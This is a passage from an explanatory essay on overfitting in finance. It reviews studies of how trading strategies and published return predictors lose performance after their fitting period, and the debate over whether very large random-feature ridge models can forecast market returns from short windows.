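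The exponent also depends on the date from which time is counted. Counting from Bitcoin's first block in January 2009 gives 5.65, while counting from 1,000 days earlier gives 8.09 and lowers R² only from 0.960 to 0.946. January 2009 is a natural choice and fits best, but this sensitivity makes it hard to regard the power law as a law of Bitcoin's growth. It is a reasonable summary of 16 years of slowing growth, and its forecasts will probably be useful only while that pattern continues.

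## How much performance is lost on average, and why

The Twitter, Google and Bitcoin models are well known partly because they failed, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Researchers have also tracked whole groups of models and trading strategies in the years after their fitting period.

| Group | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 888 algorithms on the Quantopian website | 2010 to early 2015, then nine months | Earlier Sharpe ratios explain 1–2% of the variation in later ones |
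| 215 strategies sold by banks | 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 live, on average | Median Sharpe ratio falls from 1.20 to 0.31 |
| 1,726 strategies sold by ten institutions | 2009–2025 | Average return falls from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after |
| 97 published predictors of share returns | Data to 2013 | Average return is 26% lower after the original sample and 58% lower after publication |
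| 16 published predictors of the US market | Data to 2005 | Four are significant in-sample, and one of those is also significant out-of-sample |
| 29 newer predictors of the US market | Data to 2021 | Over a third lose in-sample significance, and half of the rest forecast poorly |

### Trading strategies after launch

On Quantopian, anyone could write a trading algorithm and backtest it. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared users' backtests with the same algorithms' results from June 2015 to February 2016. Algorithms with higher backtested returns had slightly lower returns later, according to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*.

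Nine months is too short to tell whether the backtests were worthless, even though the R² was only 1–2%. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over nine months has a standard error of about 1.15. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3 and none had been overfitted, luck would still limit the R² to about 2%. Volatility is much easier to measure over a short period, and its R² was 67%.

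Better evidence of overfitting is that the more days of backtesting a user had run, the further the algorithm's later performance fell short of its backtest. Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to predict the later Sharpe ratio from many backtest statistics, and the best model reached an R² of 0.17. The ten algorithms it ranked highest went on to have a combined Sharpe ratio of 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the ten with the best backtested ratios. This result is encouraging, but the researchers tried several techniques on a single nine-month period.

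Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) studied longer records of 215 rule-based strategies that 15 investment banks sold to clients, such as buying cheap shares or high-interest currencies. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) notes that they selected strategies with enough data from a database of about 3,000. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that only 18 of the 215 matched their backtested Sharpe ratio after launch, and that 65 earned less than cash.

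Selection alone could produce a gap this large. If a bank tried about 300 independent versions of a strategy on 10.7 years of data, all with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, the best backtest would have a ratio of about 1.20. A computer can easily try that many. The most complex strategies, which offer more versions to choose from, deteriorated about 30% more than the simplest. The 65 failures are less informative, because even if every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about 25% would do worse than cash over 4.6 years, compared with the 30% that actually did.

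A follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh seems to contradict these results. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 and a return of 0.80% a year for 349 bank strategies from 2008 to 2017. This implies a volatility of only 0.9%, so the ratio probably describes all the strategies combined in one portfolio. If each strategy had a ratio of 0.31 and their average correlation were 0.12, the portfolio's ratio would be about 0.31/√0.12, or 0.89. Weak strategies can therefore be useful together, although those that traded shares had a ratio of only 0.21.

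#### A 2026 estimate

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) is the largest and most recent study. Liu rescaled every strategy's returns to a volatility of 10% a year, so the fall in annual return from 4.1% to 1.0% means the Sharpe ratio fell from about 0.41 to 0.10. This loss of roughly three-quarters is close to the median in the earlier bank study. The decline was largest for commodities and too small to distinguish from chance for government bonds and other interest-rate strategies. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data, and the returns exclude trading costs.

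Liu argues that a backtest mostly captures a good period for that type of strategy, not the merit of the particular product. An extra point of return before launch was associated with 0.137 points more afterwards, but with only 0.034 points more when Liu measured the later return against similar strategies. These figures are hard to compare because, by Liu's definitions, the first uses rescaled returns and the second doesn't. If a typical strategy had a volatility of 5%, this difference in scaling alone would halve the figure. When Liu instead added the benchmark's return to the original regression as a control, the 0.137 hardly changed.

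The evidence on launch timing is mixed too. Strategies launched after the worst years for their type improved by about 0.8 points, while those launched after the best years lost roughly 3.5 to 4.5. But in regressions that compare strategies of the same type and launch year, a strong market before launch had no clear relation to the size of the fall. When performance is measured against similar strategies, the coefficient has the opposite sign from the one Liu's explanation implies.

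Liu proposes subtracting 5 points from the expected return for each standard deviation by which the pre-launch year was better than average, but this is too much. If conditions were normally distributed, the best and worst fifths of launch years would be about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a gap of four or five points between them implies less than 2 points per standard deviation.

### Published predictors of share returns

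McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies, such as a share's recent price rise or its company's book value relative to its price. For most predictors, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. The average return was 0.58% a month in the original samples, which covered about 27 years on average.

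They then used two dates to separate the causes of the decline. The boost from overfitting should vanish when the sample ends, while competition should increase when traders learn about the predictor, roughly at publication. On average, publication came 56 months after the end of the sample. The 26% decline between the two dates is an upper estimate of the effect of overfitting, because some traders may have known about the predictor before publication, as drafts typically appeared online about a year earlier. The further decline of 32 percentage points after publication, which brings the total to 58%, is a lower estimate of the effect of publication.

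#### Does this separate the causes?

The method relies on patterns either lasting or disappearing for one of these two reasons, but a real pattern might also fade slowly as markets change. Suppose that nobody overfitted, that publication had no effect and that every pattern weakened by about 8% a year from the end of its sample. With the average dates in the study, returns would then be about 17% lower before publication and 57% lower afterwards. Those figures are not far from the study's actual results, and the method would wrongly attribute 40 percentage points of the decline to publication.

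The year-by-year results fit slow fading less well. The decline deepened in the third and fourth years after publication and then stopped growing, whereas slow fading would have continued. However, estimates for single years are noisy. The average t-statistic implies a standard error of roughly 0.1 percentage points of monthly return for one year, while the declines were between 0.2 and 0.43 points. Overfitting inflates only in-sample returns, so returns should have fallen as soon as the sample ended, but they didn't fall at all in the first 12 months. Noise could explain this too.

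McLean and Pontiff ran several further checks:

- They compared predictors with each other in the same calendar month. Some had already been published and others hadn't, so a change that affected all of them equally, such as cheaper trading, cancels out. The post-publication decline was still 53%.
- They looked at the cost of trading on each predictor. Returns after publication were higher for predictors that relied on small, volatile or illiquid shares, which are harder for traders to exploit. Overfitting alone gives no obvious reason for this.
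- They looked for signs of trading. After publication, volume rose in the shares that the predictor selected, and the predictor's returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors.

These checks make it likely that competition caused part of the decline, but they don't show how much. Signals found by mechanically searching company data keep about half of their original return in later years, much like published predictors. If publication caused most of the decline, unpublished signals would probably hold up better. But traders may have found some of these signals independently, or the signals may overlap with published ones.

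Other estimates divide the decline differently. Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, modelled how journals select significant results and estimated that this selection inflates returns by only about 12%. Liu cites work by Falck and colleagues that found a 43% decline after publication and attributed most of it to overfitting. Overfitting therefore probably accounts for between an eighth and a third of a typical published predictor's original return, and the evidence doesn't support a narrower range.

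#### Older data and changed markets

Data from before the original sample can help, because competition from readers of a paper can't affect earlier years.

| Cause of the decline | Before the original sample | After the sample, before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Competition | Strong | Mostly strong | Weaker |
| Changed market | Depends on the date of the change | Depends on the date of the change | Depends on the date of the change |

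Linnainmaa and Roberts (2018), in *The History of the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, collected accounting data from before the years that most studies cover. Many predictors based on company accounts did poorly both before and after those years, which suggests overfitting. The test isn't conclusive, because differences in markets and accounting rules could also explain why a predictor failed in the 1930s.

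A changed market is easiest to recognise when many related rules stop working at the same time, whether or not anyone had published them. LeCompte's *Best Way to Guard Against Investment Strategy Flame-outs?* summarises an example from Michael Harris. Until 1997, a daily rise in the S&P 500 tended to be followed by another rise the next day. Since then, daily moves have more often reversed. Trend-following rules stopped working, and rules that bet on reversals began to work. Falling trading costs may have helped to cause this change. Investors usually can't confirm such a change until long after it happens.

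### How much published work is false?

Studies disagree widely about how many predictors of individual share returns replicate. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) tested 452 predictors and found that 65% missed the usual t-statistic of 1.96 and 82% missed a stricter hurdle that allows for multiple testing. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) estimated that about 82% replicate. *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) reproduced a significant result for 98% of the 161 predictors that were clearly significant in the original papers.

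Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as a successful replication. Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods closely, so their 98% success rate shows that the published calculations were mostly correct. It is only weak evidence against overfitting, because an overfitted result will appear again in the same data.

Hou and colleagues reduced the influence of the smallest companies, which make up about 60% of US listed companies but only 3% of their total value. Many predictors work mainly in these companies' shares, which are expensive to trade, so a predictor that fails this test may describe a real pattern that few investors could exploit. Hou and colleagues' list also included variables that the original papers had not found significant.

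Jensen and colleagues adjusted returns for market movements and estimated related predictors together in one statistical model. If several measures of profitability all predict returns, each counts as evidence for the others. This can be more accurate than judging each predictor separately, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how similar the predictors are. Their most useful evidence on overfitting comes from other countries. Liu reports that they tested 153 factors in 93 countries and that most held up. These data are new, but markets move together and the foreign samples often cover the same years as the American ones.

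It therefore seems wrong to call most published predictors of share returns pure noise, but their future returns are unlikely to be as high as the published ones, especially after trading costs.

### Forecasting the whole market

Predictors of the whole market are closer to what the analyst with 104 weekly returns is trying to find, and they have performed worse. In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2008) used a yearly walk-forward test to compare each published model with a forecast equal to the average return so far. Twelve of the 16 predictors in the table at the start of this section were no longer significant even in-sample. The next table shows adjusted R² values for the other four and for a regression that combined the predictors.

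| Predictor of the annual return above cash | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Shares as a proportion of new shares and debt issued | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| Net issues of shares, relative to market value | 8.2% | −5.1% |
| Business investment relative to capital | 6.6% | −1.8% |
| Book value relative to price | 3.2% | −1.7% |
| All predictors together | 13.8% | −139.0% |

The last row is an extreme case of estimation error, because the first fits used more than a dozen predictors and only about 20 annual observations. Welch and Goyal also found leakage in a predictor based on consumption, wealth and income. Its out-of-sample R² was 16.8% when it was built using the full sample, but −4.3% when it was built using only past data.

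Many of the models owed much of their earlier success to the oil crisis of 1973–1975, and most had forecast poorly in the 30 years since. Welch and Goyal use this timing to answer the objection that out-of-sample tests have too little power. Low power should make forecasts worst at the beginning, when there are few data for estimating the coefficients, but these models forecast better early on and worse later. That is good evidence of instability, although it doesn't show whether the relations changed or never existed.

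#### Campbell and Thompson's reply

Campbell and Thompson replied that no sensible investor would follow every forecast of an unrestricted regression. In the early 1930s, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, which should have pointed to high future returns. But the coefficient estimated from the data available then had the wrong sign, so the regression forecast a loss. They therefore replaced any coefficient whose sign contradicted theory, and any negative forecast, with zero. With these restrictions, all four ratios of company value to price and three predictors based on interest rates had an out-of-sample R² of at least 2% for annual returns.

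Restrictions like these reduce estimation error without adding parameters to estimate, and they would also be reasonable for a small weekly model. But they weren't tested on completely fresh data, because Campbell and Thompson proposed them after seeing the unrestricted models fail, and checked the theoretical signs against the full sample, which an investor in 1930 didn't have.

In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier draft, Campbell and Thompson also point out that a genuine predictor can easily do badly for a long time. A rough calculation supports them. A predictor with a true monthly R² of 0.5% and an exactly known coefficient will still forecast less accurately than the average return in about 35% of ten-year periods and about a quarter of 30-year periods. A long failure of one predictor is therefore weak evidence against it, but the poor record of nearly all predictors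 is harder to attribute to bad luck.

Both sides found that ordinary regressions forecast poorly. They disagree mainly about how to use the data, and Campbell and Thompson consider the small predictability that remains worth having.

#### The update

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise for 29 variables from 26 later papers. By the figures in the first table, fewer than a third both kept their in-sample significance and avoided poor out-of-sample results. The test was lenient because the data included the periods the original researchers had used to find the variables.

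Results for the older predictors also changed. In the 2008 annual tests, only the proportion of shares in new issues had a significant out-of-sample result. With data to 2020, Welch and colleagues report an out-of-sample R² of −15.7% for one annual version of this predictor and −0.3% for another. Business investment relative to capital improved, to 2.3% in quarterly data. The highest figure, 16.7%, is for a measure of accruals, which are profits that companies have recorded but not yet received in cash. The accruals result may be real, but it is the best of several dozen and comes from annual data, which provide few forecasts.

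### What carries over to one weekly series

An analyst can't apply these average declines directly to a model of one index. McLean and Pontiff say they didn't study forecasts of a series over time. Their predictors have two advantages over a forecast of one index. They rank hundreds or thousands of shares every month, so movements of the whole market largely cancel out, and luck at individual companies averages out.

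The published predictors were also tested on much longer samples, and the average one had a t-statistic of 3.55 over 323 months. Over two years, a predictor of the same strength would have an expected t-statistic of only about 1, so an analyst with 104 weeks of data would usually miss it. If a weekly model looks much stronger than that after two years, luck probably explains more of its result than it does for a published predictor.

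The percentage lost depends on the size of the luck relative to the true effect. The 26% decline in McLean and Pontiff's study is about 0.9 standard errors of the average predictor's return. With two years of data, 0.9 standard errors of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.65, which is more than the US stock market's Sharpe ratio. Choosing the best of 40 independent versions adds about 1.55 to the ratio by luck alone. Cutting the analyst's backtested ratio by 26%, or even by 58%, could therefore still show a large profit when the true profit is zero. The expected loss for a small weekly model has to be calculated from its own number of observations, predictors and trials.

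## Can a model with more parameters than observations forecast returns?

With 104 weeks of data, each extra useless predictor lowers expected out-of-sample R² by about one percentage point, which is a good reason to keep models small. The strongest challenge to this advice is *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), in which Kelly, Malamud and Zhou forecast the US stock market with up to 12,000 coefficients fitted to as few as 12 monthly returns. A trading strategy based on these forecasts was profitable over 90 years. Critics argue that the profits came from following recent market trends and not from any information in the predictors, and for windows this short they have the better evidence.

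### Fitting 12,000 coefficients to 12 returns

The model starts with 15 predictors, including the dividend yield, interest rates, inflation and the market's return in the previous month. A computer draws 15 random weights, calculates the weighted sum of the predictors, and takes the sine and cosine of the result to get two random features. Kelly and colleagues drew 6,000 sets of weights to get 12,000 features. The random weights stay fixed, and the regression estimates one coefficient for each feature. Adding up many sine and cosine waves can produce almost any smooth curve, so the regression can approximate a relation of unknown shape, such as one in which interest rates matter only when shares are expensive.

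With more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the sample perfectly, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Ridge regression does, because it penalises large coefficients. As the penalty approaches zero, its solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the ridgeless solution. A larger penalty makes the coefficients smaller, but the model no longer fits the sample perfectly.

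### Why the error rises and then falls

Suppose there is one past monthly return, +2%, and each feature is randomly +1 or −1 each month. With a single feature, a perfect fit needs a coefficient of 2 or −2, so the next forecast is +2% or −2%. With 100 features, the ridgeless solution has 100 coefficients, each 0.02 or −0.02. By the next month about half the features have changed sign, so their contributions mostly cancel and the forecast is typically about 0.2% from zero. Both models fit the past return perfectly, but the larger one makes much smaller forecasts.

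The table shows the same effect for 104 weekly returns and useless, unrelated, normally distributed predictors. The regressions have no constant, and the benchmark is a forecast of zero.

| Predictors | Expected out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| 8 | −8% |
| 52 | −102% |
| 94 | −1,044% |
| 114 | −1,156% |
| 208 | −101% |
| 1,040 | −11% |
| 10,400 | −1% |

Forecast error is worst when the number of predictors is close to the number of observations, because fitting the sample then often requires huge coefficients. Adding predictors beyond that point creates more ways to fit the sample with small coefficients, so the error falls. Statisticians call this pattern "double descent" because the error can also fall at the start, if the first few predictors are useful.

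Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* that the second fall in error happens even if the predictors contain no information. The forecasts shrink towards zero, or towards the average return if the regression has a constant. A falling error in very large models is therefore not evidence that they have learned anything.

Kelly and colleagues also argue from theory that if returns depend on the predictors in some unknown way, extra features improve the approximation. They prove that, under certain conditions on the features, expected R² and the expected Sharpe ratio both keep rising with the number of features, provided the best penalty is used for each number. The proof assumes that this dependence exists, so it can't show that stock returns are predictable.

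### Ninety years of forecasts

Kelly and colleagues used monthly US market returns from 1926 to 2020. Each month, they fitted the model to the previous 12, 60 or 120 months and forecast the next one. The strategy's position in the market was proportional to the forecast, so a negative forecast meant betting on a fall. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of random features and averaged the results. The table shows the results for the 12-month window. The information ratio is the Sharpe ratio of the part of the strategy's return that holding the market doesn't explain.

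| Model | Penalty | Out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 predictors | Almost none | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 15 predictors | Heavy | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12,000 features | Heavy | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The introduction to the working paper describes 0.47 as an improvement on holding the market, but the results table gives it as the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. Guo and colleagues put the market's Sharpe ratio at 0.51 for 1931–2020, so the strategy alone did slightly worse than the market. It could still be a useful addition to a market holding, because its information ratio was 0.31, with a t-statistic of 2.9. Combining the two in the best proportions would have given a Sharpe ratio of √(0.51² + 0.31²), or 0.60. However, Kelly and colleagues found that information ratios were only about half as large after 1974 as before.

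The penalty also mattered far more than the extra features. With a heavy penalty, a model using the 15 original predictors had nearly the same Sharpe ratio as one using the 12,000 features. However, the larger model had an information ratio of 0.26 relative to the smaller one.

#### A negative R² with a positive profit

In the middle row of the table, R² is −3.8% but the Sharpe ratio is 0.46. This is possible because R² falls when forecasts are too large, but the Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on their scale, since doubling every position doubles both the return and the risk.

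Suppose the market's average return is zero and the best possible forecasts account for 1% of the variation in monthly returns. Trading in proportion to these forecasts gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.34. If a model's forecasts are always five times too large, its R² is −15% (2 × 5 × 1% − 5² × 1%), but its Sharpe ratio is still about 0.34. Forecasts with a negative R² can therefore still be useful to a trader. However, a positive Sharpe ratio doesn't prove that forecasts are useful, because a constant positive forecast earns the market's own ratio.

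### How the model becomes an average of recent returns

*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) shows that when features outnumber observations, the ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the fitting window. Each return's weight depends on how closely today's predictors resemble the predictors that preceded that return. Ridge forecasts with a larger penalty are also weighted sums of past returns.

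In a small example, a model with no constant and a penalty of 100 is fitted to three past returns, using thousands of random features built from one predictor. The predictor has been rising by 0.2 a month. With the settings Kelly and colleagues used, the similarity between two months is about e^(−2d²), where d is the difference between the predictor's values in those months.

| Past return | Predictor's change since the month before that return | Similarity | Share of total weight |
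|---|---|---|---|
| +3% (latest) | 0.2 | 0.92 | 43% |
| −1% | 0.4 | 0.73 | 34% |
| +2% | 0.6 | 0.49 | 23% |

With such a heavy penalty, each return's weight is roughly its similarity divided by 100. The forecast is (0.92 × 3 − 0.73 × 1 + 0.49 × 2)/100, or about 0.03%. Its tiny scale doesn't affect the Sharpe ratio. The model forecasts a rise because recent returns were positive on balance, and it gives the latest return the most weight.

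The weights depend only on the predictor, so they would be the same in a market where rises tended to precede falls. If the predictor had moved twice as fast, the similarities would be 0.73, 0.28 and 0.06. Their total would be half as large, so the strategy would typically take smaller positions. The result is a momentum strategy, which bets that recent trends will continue, and it trades less when the predictors are volatile.

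If the model also includes a constant that the penalty doesn't shrink, a heavy enough penalty removes the features' influence and leaves the plain average of the three returns, 1.3%. In *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, Elmore and Strauss (2025) found a correlation of 97.5% between heavily penalised random-feature forecasts and the average return of the past 12 months.

### Did the model learn anything from its predictors?

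Nagel imitated the ridgeless version of the strategy with a simple rule. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. Accounting for the market and this rule reduced the complex strategy's extra return by about two-thirds and its t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9. This evidence is inconclusive because Nagel designed the rule after studying the strategy and because about a third of the extra return remains.

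Two experiments with altered data are more convincing. In one, Nagel added an artificial component to market returns that made them tend to reverse. A model that learned from this data should have stopped following trends, but Nagel's model continued and lost money, with a t-statistic of −1.8. In the other, he randomly reversed the direction of changes in the predictors, which removed most of their information about returns but kept their persistence and volatility. The information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. Nagel acknowledges that volatility might predict returns, so the second experiment doesn't remove every possible signal.

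Nagel also calculated how much a model could learn from 12 months of data if returns depended on 12,000 unrelated and equally important predictors. With the noise that Kelly and colleagues assume in their theoretical examples, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02. Even without noise, it would be only about 0.10, because 12 observations leave most of the 12,000 coefficients undetermined. Learning would be easier if a few patterns dominated, but then the true relation would not be very complex.

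#### The missing constant

Kelly and colleagues left the constant out of their regressions. When Guo and colleagues added one, the strategy with 12,000 features and the same heavy penalty had a correlation of 0.97 with a strategy based on the plain 12-month average. Its extra return over the market and that average had a t-statistic of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues also tried choosing the penalty by testing on the last month of each window. In 48% of months, this selected the largest available penalty, which effectively discards the predictors.

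The plain average explains less of the original version's return. That version has no constant, and its extra return has a t-statistic of 1.8, just short of the usual threshold. But its features don't average zero within each window, so their coefficients can partly stand in for the missing constant. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average, the Sharpe ratio dropped from 0.46 to 0.12.

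They also found that the 12-month average worked well only in the earlier decades. From 1931 to 1974, trading on it gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the market. From 1975 to 2020, it gave 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market. A strategy that mostly repeats this average would therefore have looked good over the full sample even if its model had learned nothing.

#### Averaging, noisy predictors and sample size

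Nagel summarises several other criticisms. Jonathan Berk points out that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 separate strategies, so an investor could not have earned them. When Daniel Buncic averaged the 1,000 forecasts before measuring performance and also included a constant, adding features no longer improved performance. Cartea, Jin and Shi show that measurement errors in the predictors can limit the benefit of extra features. Hasan Fallahgoul derives theoretical limits on learning and concludes that a model cannot learn a complex relation from windows this short.

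### The reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) respond that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the empirical findings. Both Nagel and Guo et al. discuss several of Kelly and Malamud's arguments.

Kelly and Malamud say that averaging many small models effectively produces one large model, so Buncic's comparison doesn't show that small models are as good. This is a fair point about how to measure complexity, but it doesn't show that either kind of model learned anything from 12 months of data.

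They justify leaving out the constant by saying that the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. But the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility. Guo and colleagues calculate that the average of these scaled returns is 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5, so the constant matters.

Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel built his momentum rule with hindsight. That is a reasonable objection to the rule, but it doesn't apply to Nagel's experiments with altered data or to the plain average, which forecasters used as a benchmark long before this debate.

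Their own experiment replaced the predictors with equally persistent artificial series, and the strategy lost its advantage. Nagel replies that these series had constant volatility, so the experiment also removed the variation that made the strategy trade less in turbulent periods. His experiment kept that variation, and most of the performance remained.

In the original study, Kelly and colleagues also found that the three most useful predictors were the ones that changed most from month to month: the previous market return and two measures of bond returns. Leaving out the market return lowered the monthly R² by 1.9 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the model uses short-term information and doesn't merely follow trends. But predictors that change quickly also affect the similarity weights, so a model can depend on them without having learned how they relate to returns.

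*The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reports that larger models also did better in other asset classes. Momentum strategies have made money in many of those markets too, so this result fits either explanation.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that double descent is real. They also agree that a heavily penalised model with thousands of coefficients can forecast better than a small unpenalised one, because the penalty leaves the large model with few effective degrees of freedom. Nagel also agrees that a complex model can beat an arbitrarily simple one given enough data.

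Kelly and Malamud accept that small samples limit what a model can learn. With Chen, they show that the gap between the R² a model achieves and the R² that is possible in principle can become very large when features outnumber observations. They also derive a minimum size for this gap. It depends on the predictors and the penalty but not on the variable being forecast, so an analyst can calculate it before using any returns.

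Research from 2026 says more about when large models work:

- Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, shows that random-feature ridge regression can beat a forecast of zero only if the penalty is large enough. The required penalty rises as the signal weakens, and a relation that changes over time makes the task harder. His trading strategy, which uses a minimum penalty based on this theory, did better than a strategy that bets on short-term reversals.
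- Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, find that when very large models succeed, they do so because their features amount to a good measure of similarity between periods. Size has no value of its own.
- *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) studies models that price many assets at once. A version that selects a few features eventually overtook one that uses them all, but only when there were more than 1,000 candidate features per observation.

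The main dispute is whether the strategy's historical profits reflect relations learned from the predictors. Nagel's experiments make this unlikely for 12-month windows, and he finds the same momentum pattern with 60- and 120-month windows. The case for large models is stronger when the data cover thousands of shares over several decades, because forecasts can then draw on many past cases similar to today's conditions.

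### What this means for 104 weekly returns

The result doesn't justify the analyst's regression, which has eight predictors and no penalty. In that range, adding useless predictors raises the error. Replacing the eight predictors with 10,000 random features and a heavy penalty would do little harm, but the forecast would probably be close to an average of recent returns, which the analyst could calculate directly.

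Using weekly instead of monthly data doesn't help much. Nagel points out that when predictors change slowly, the length of the history matters more than the number of observations. In two years, a dividend yield or an interest rate may cover only a small part of its usual range, and splitting those years into 104 weeks adds no new market conditions. If data on the predictors go back several decades, extending the sample is likely to help more than adding features.

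An analyst who still wants to try a very large model should include a constant and choose the penalty using only past data. The model then has to beat both the plain average return over the same window and an average that gives recent returns more weight. The analyst can also repeat Nagel's experiment by randomly reversing the changes in the predictors. If performance stays the same, the model probably isn't using the information in the predictors.

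Even if the model had the information ratio of 0.31 that Kelly and colleagues report, its expected t-statistic would reach 2 only after about 42 years of forecasts.
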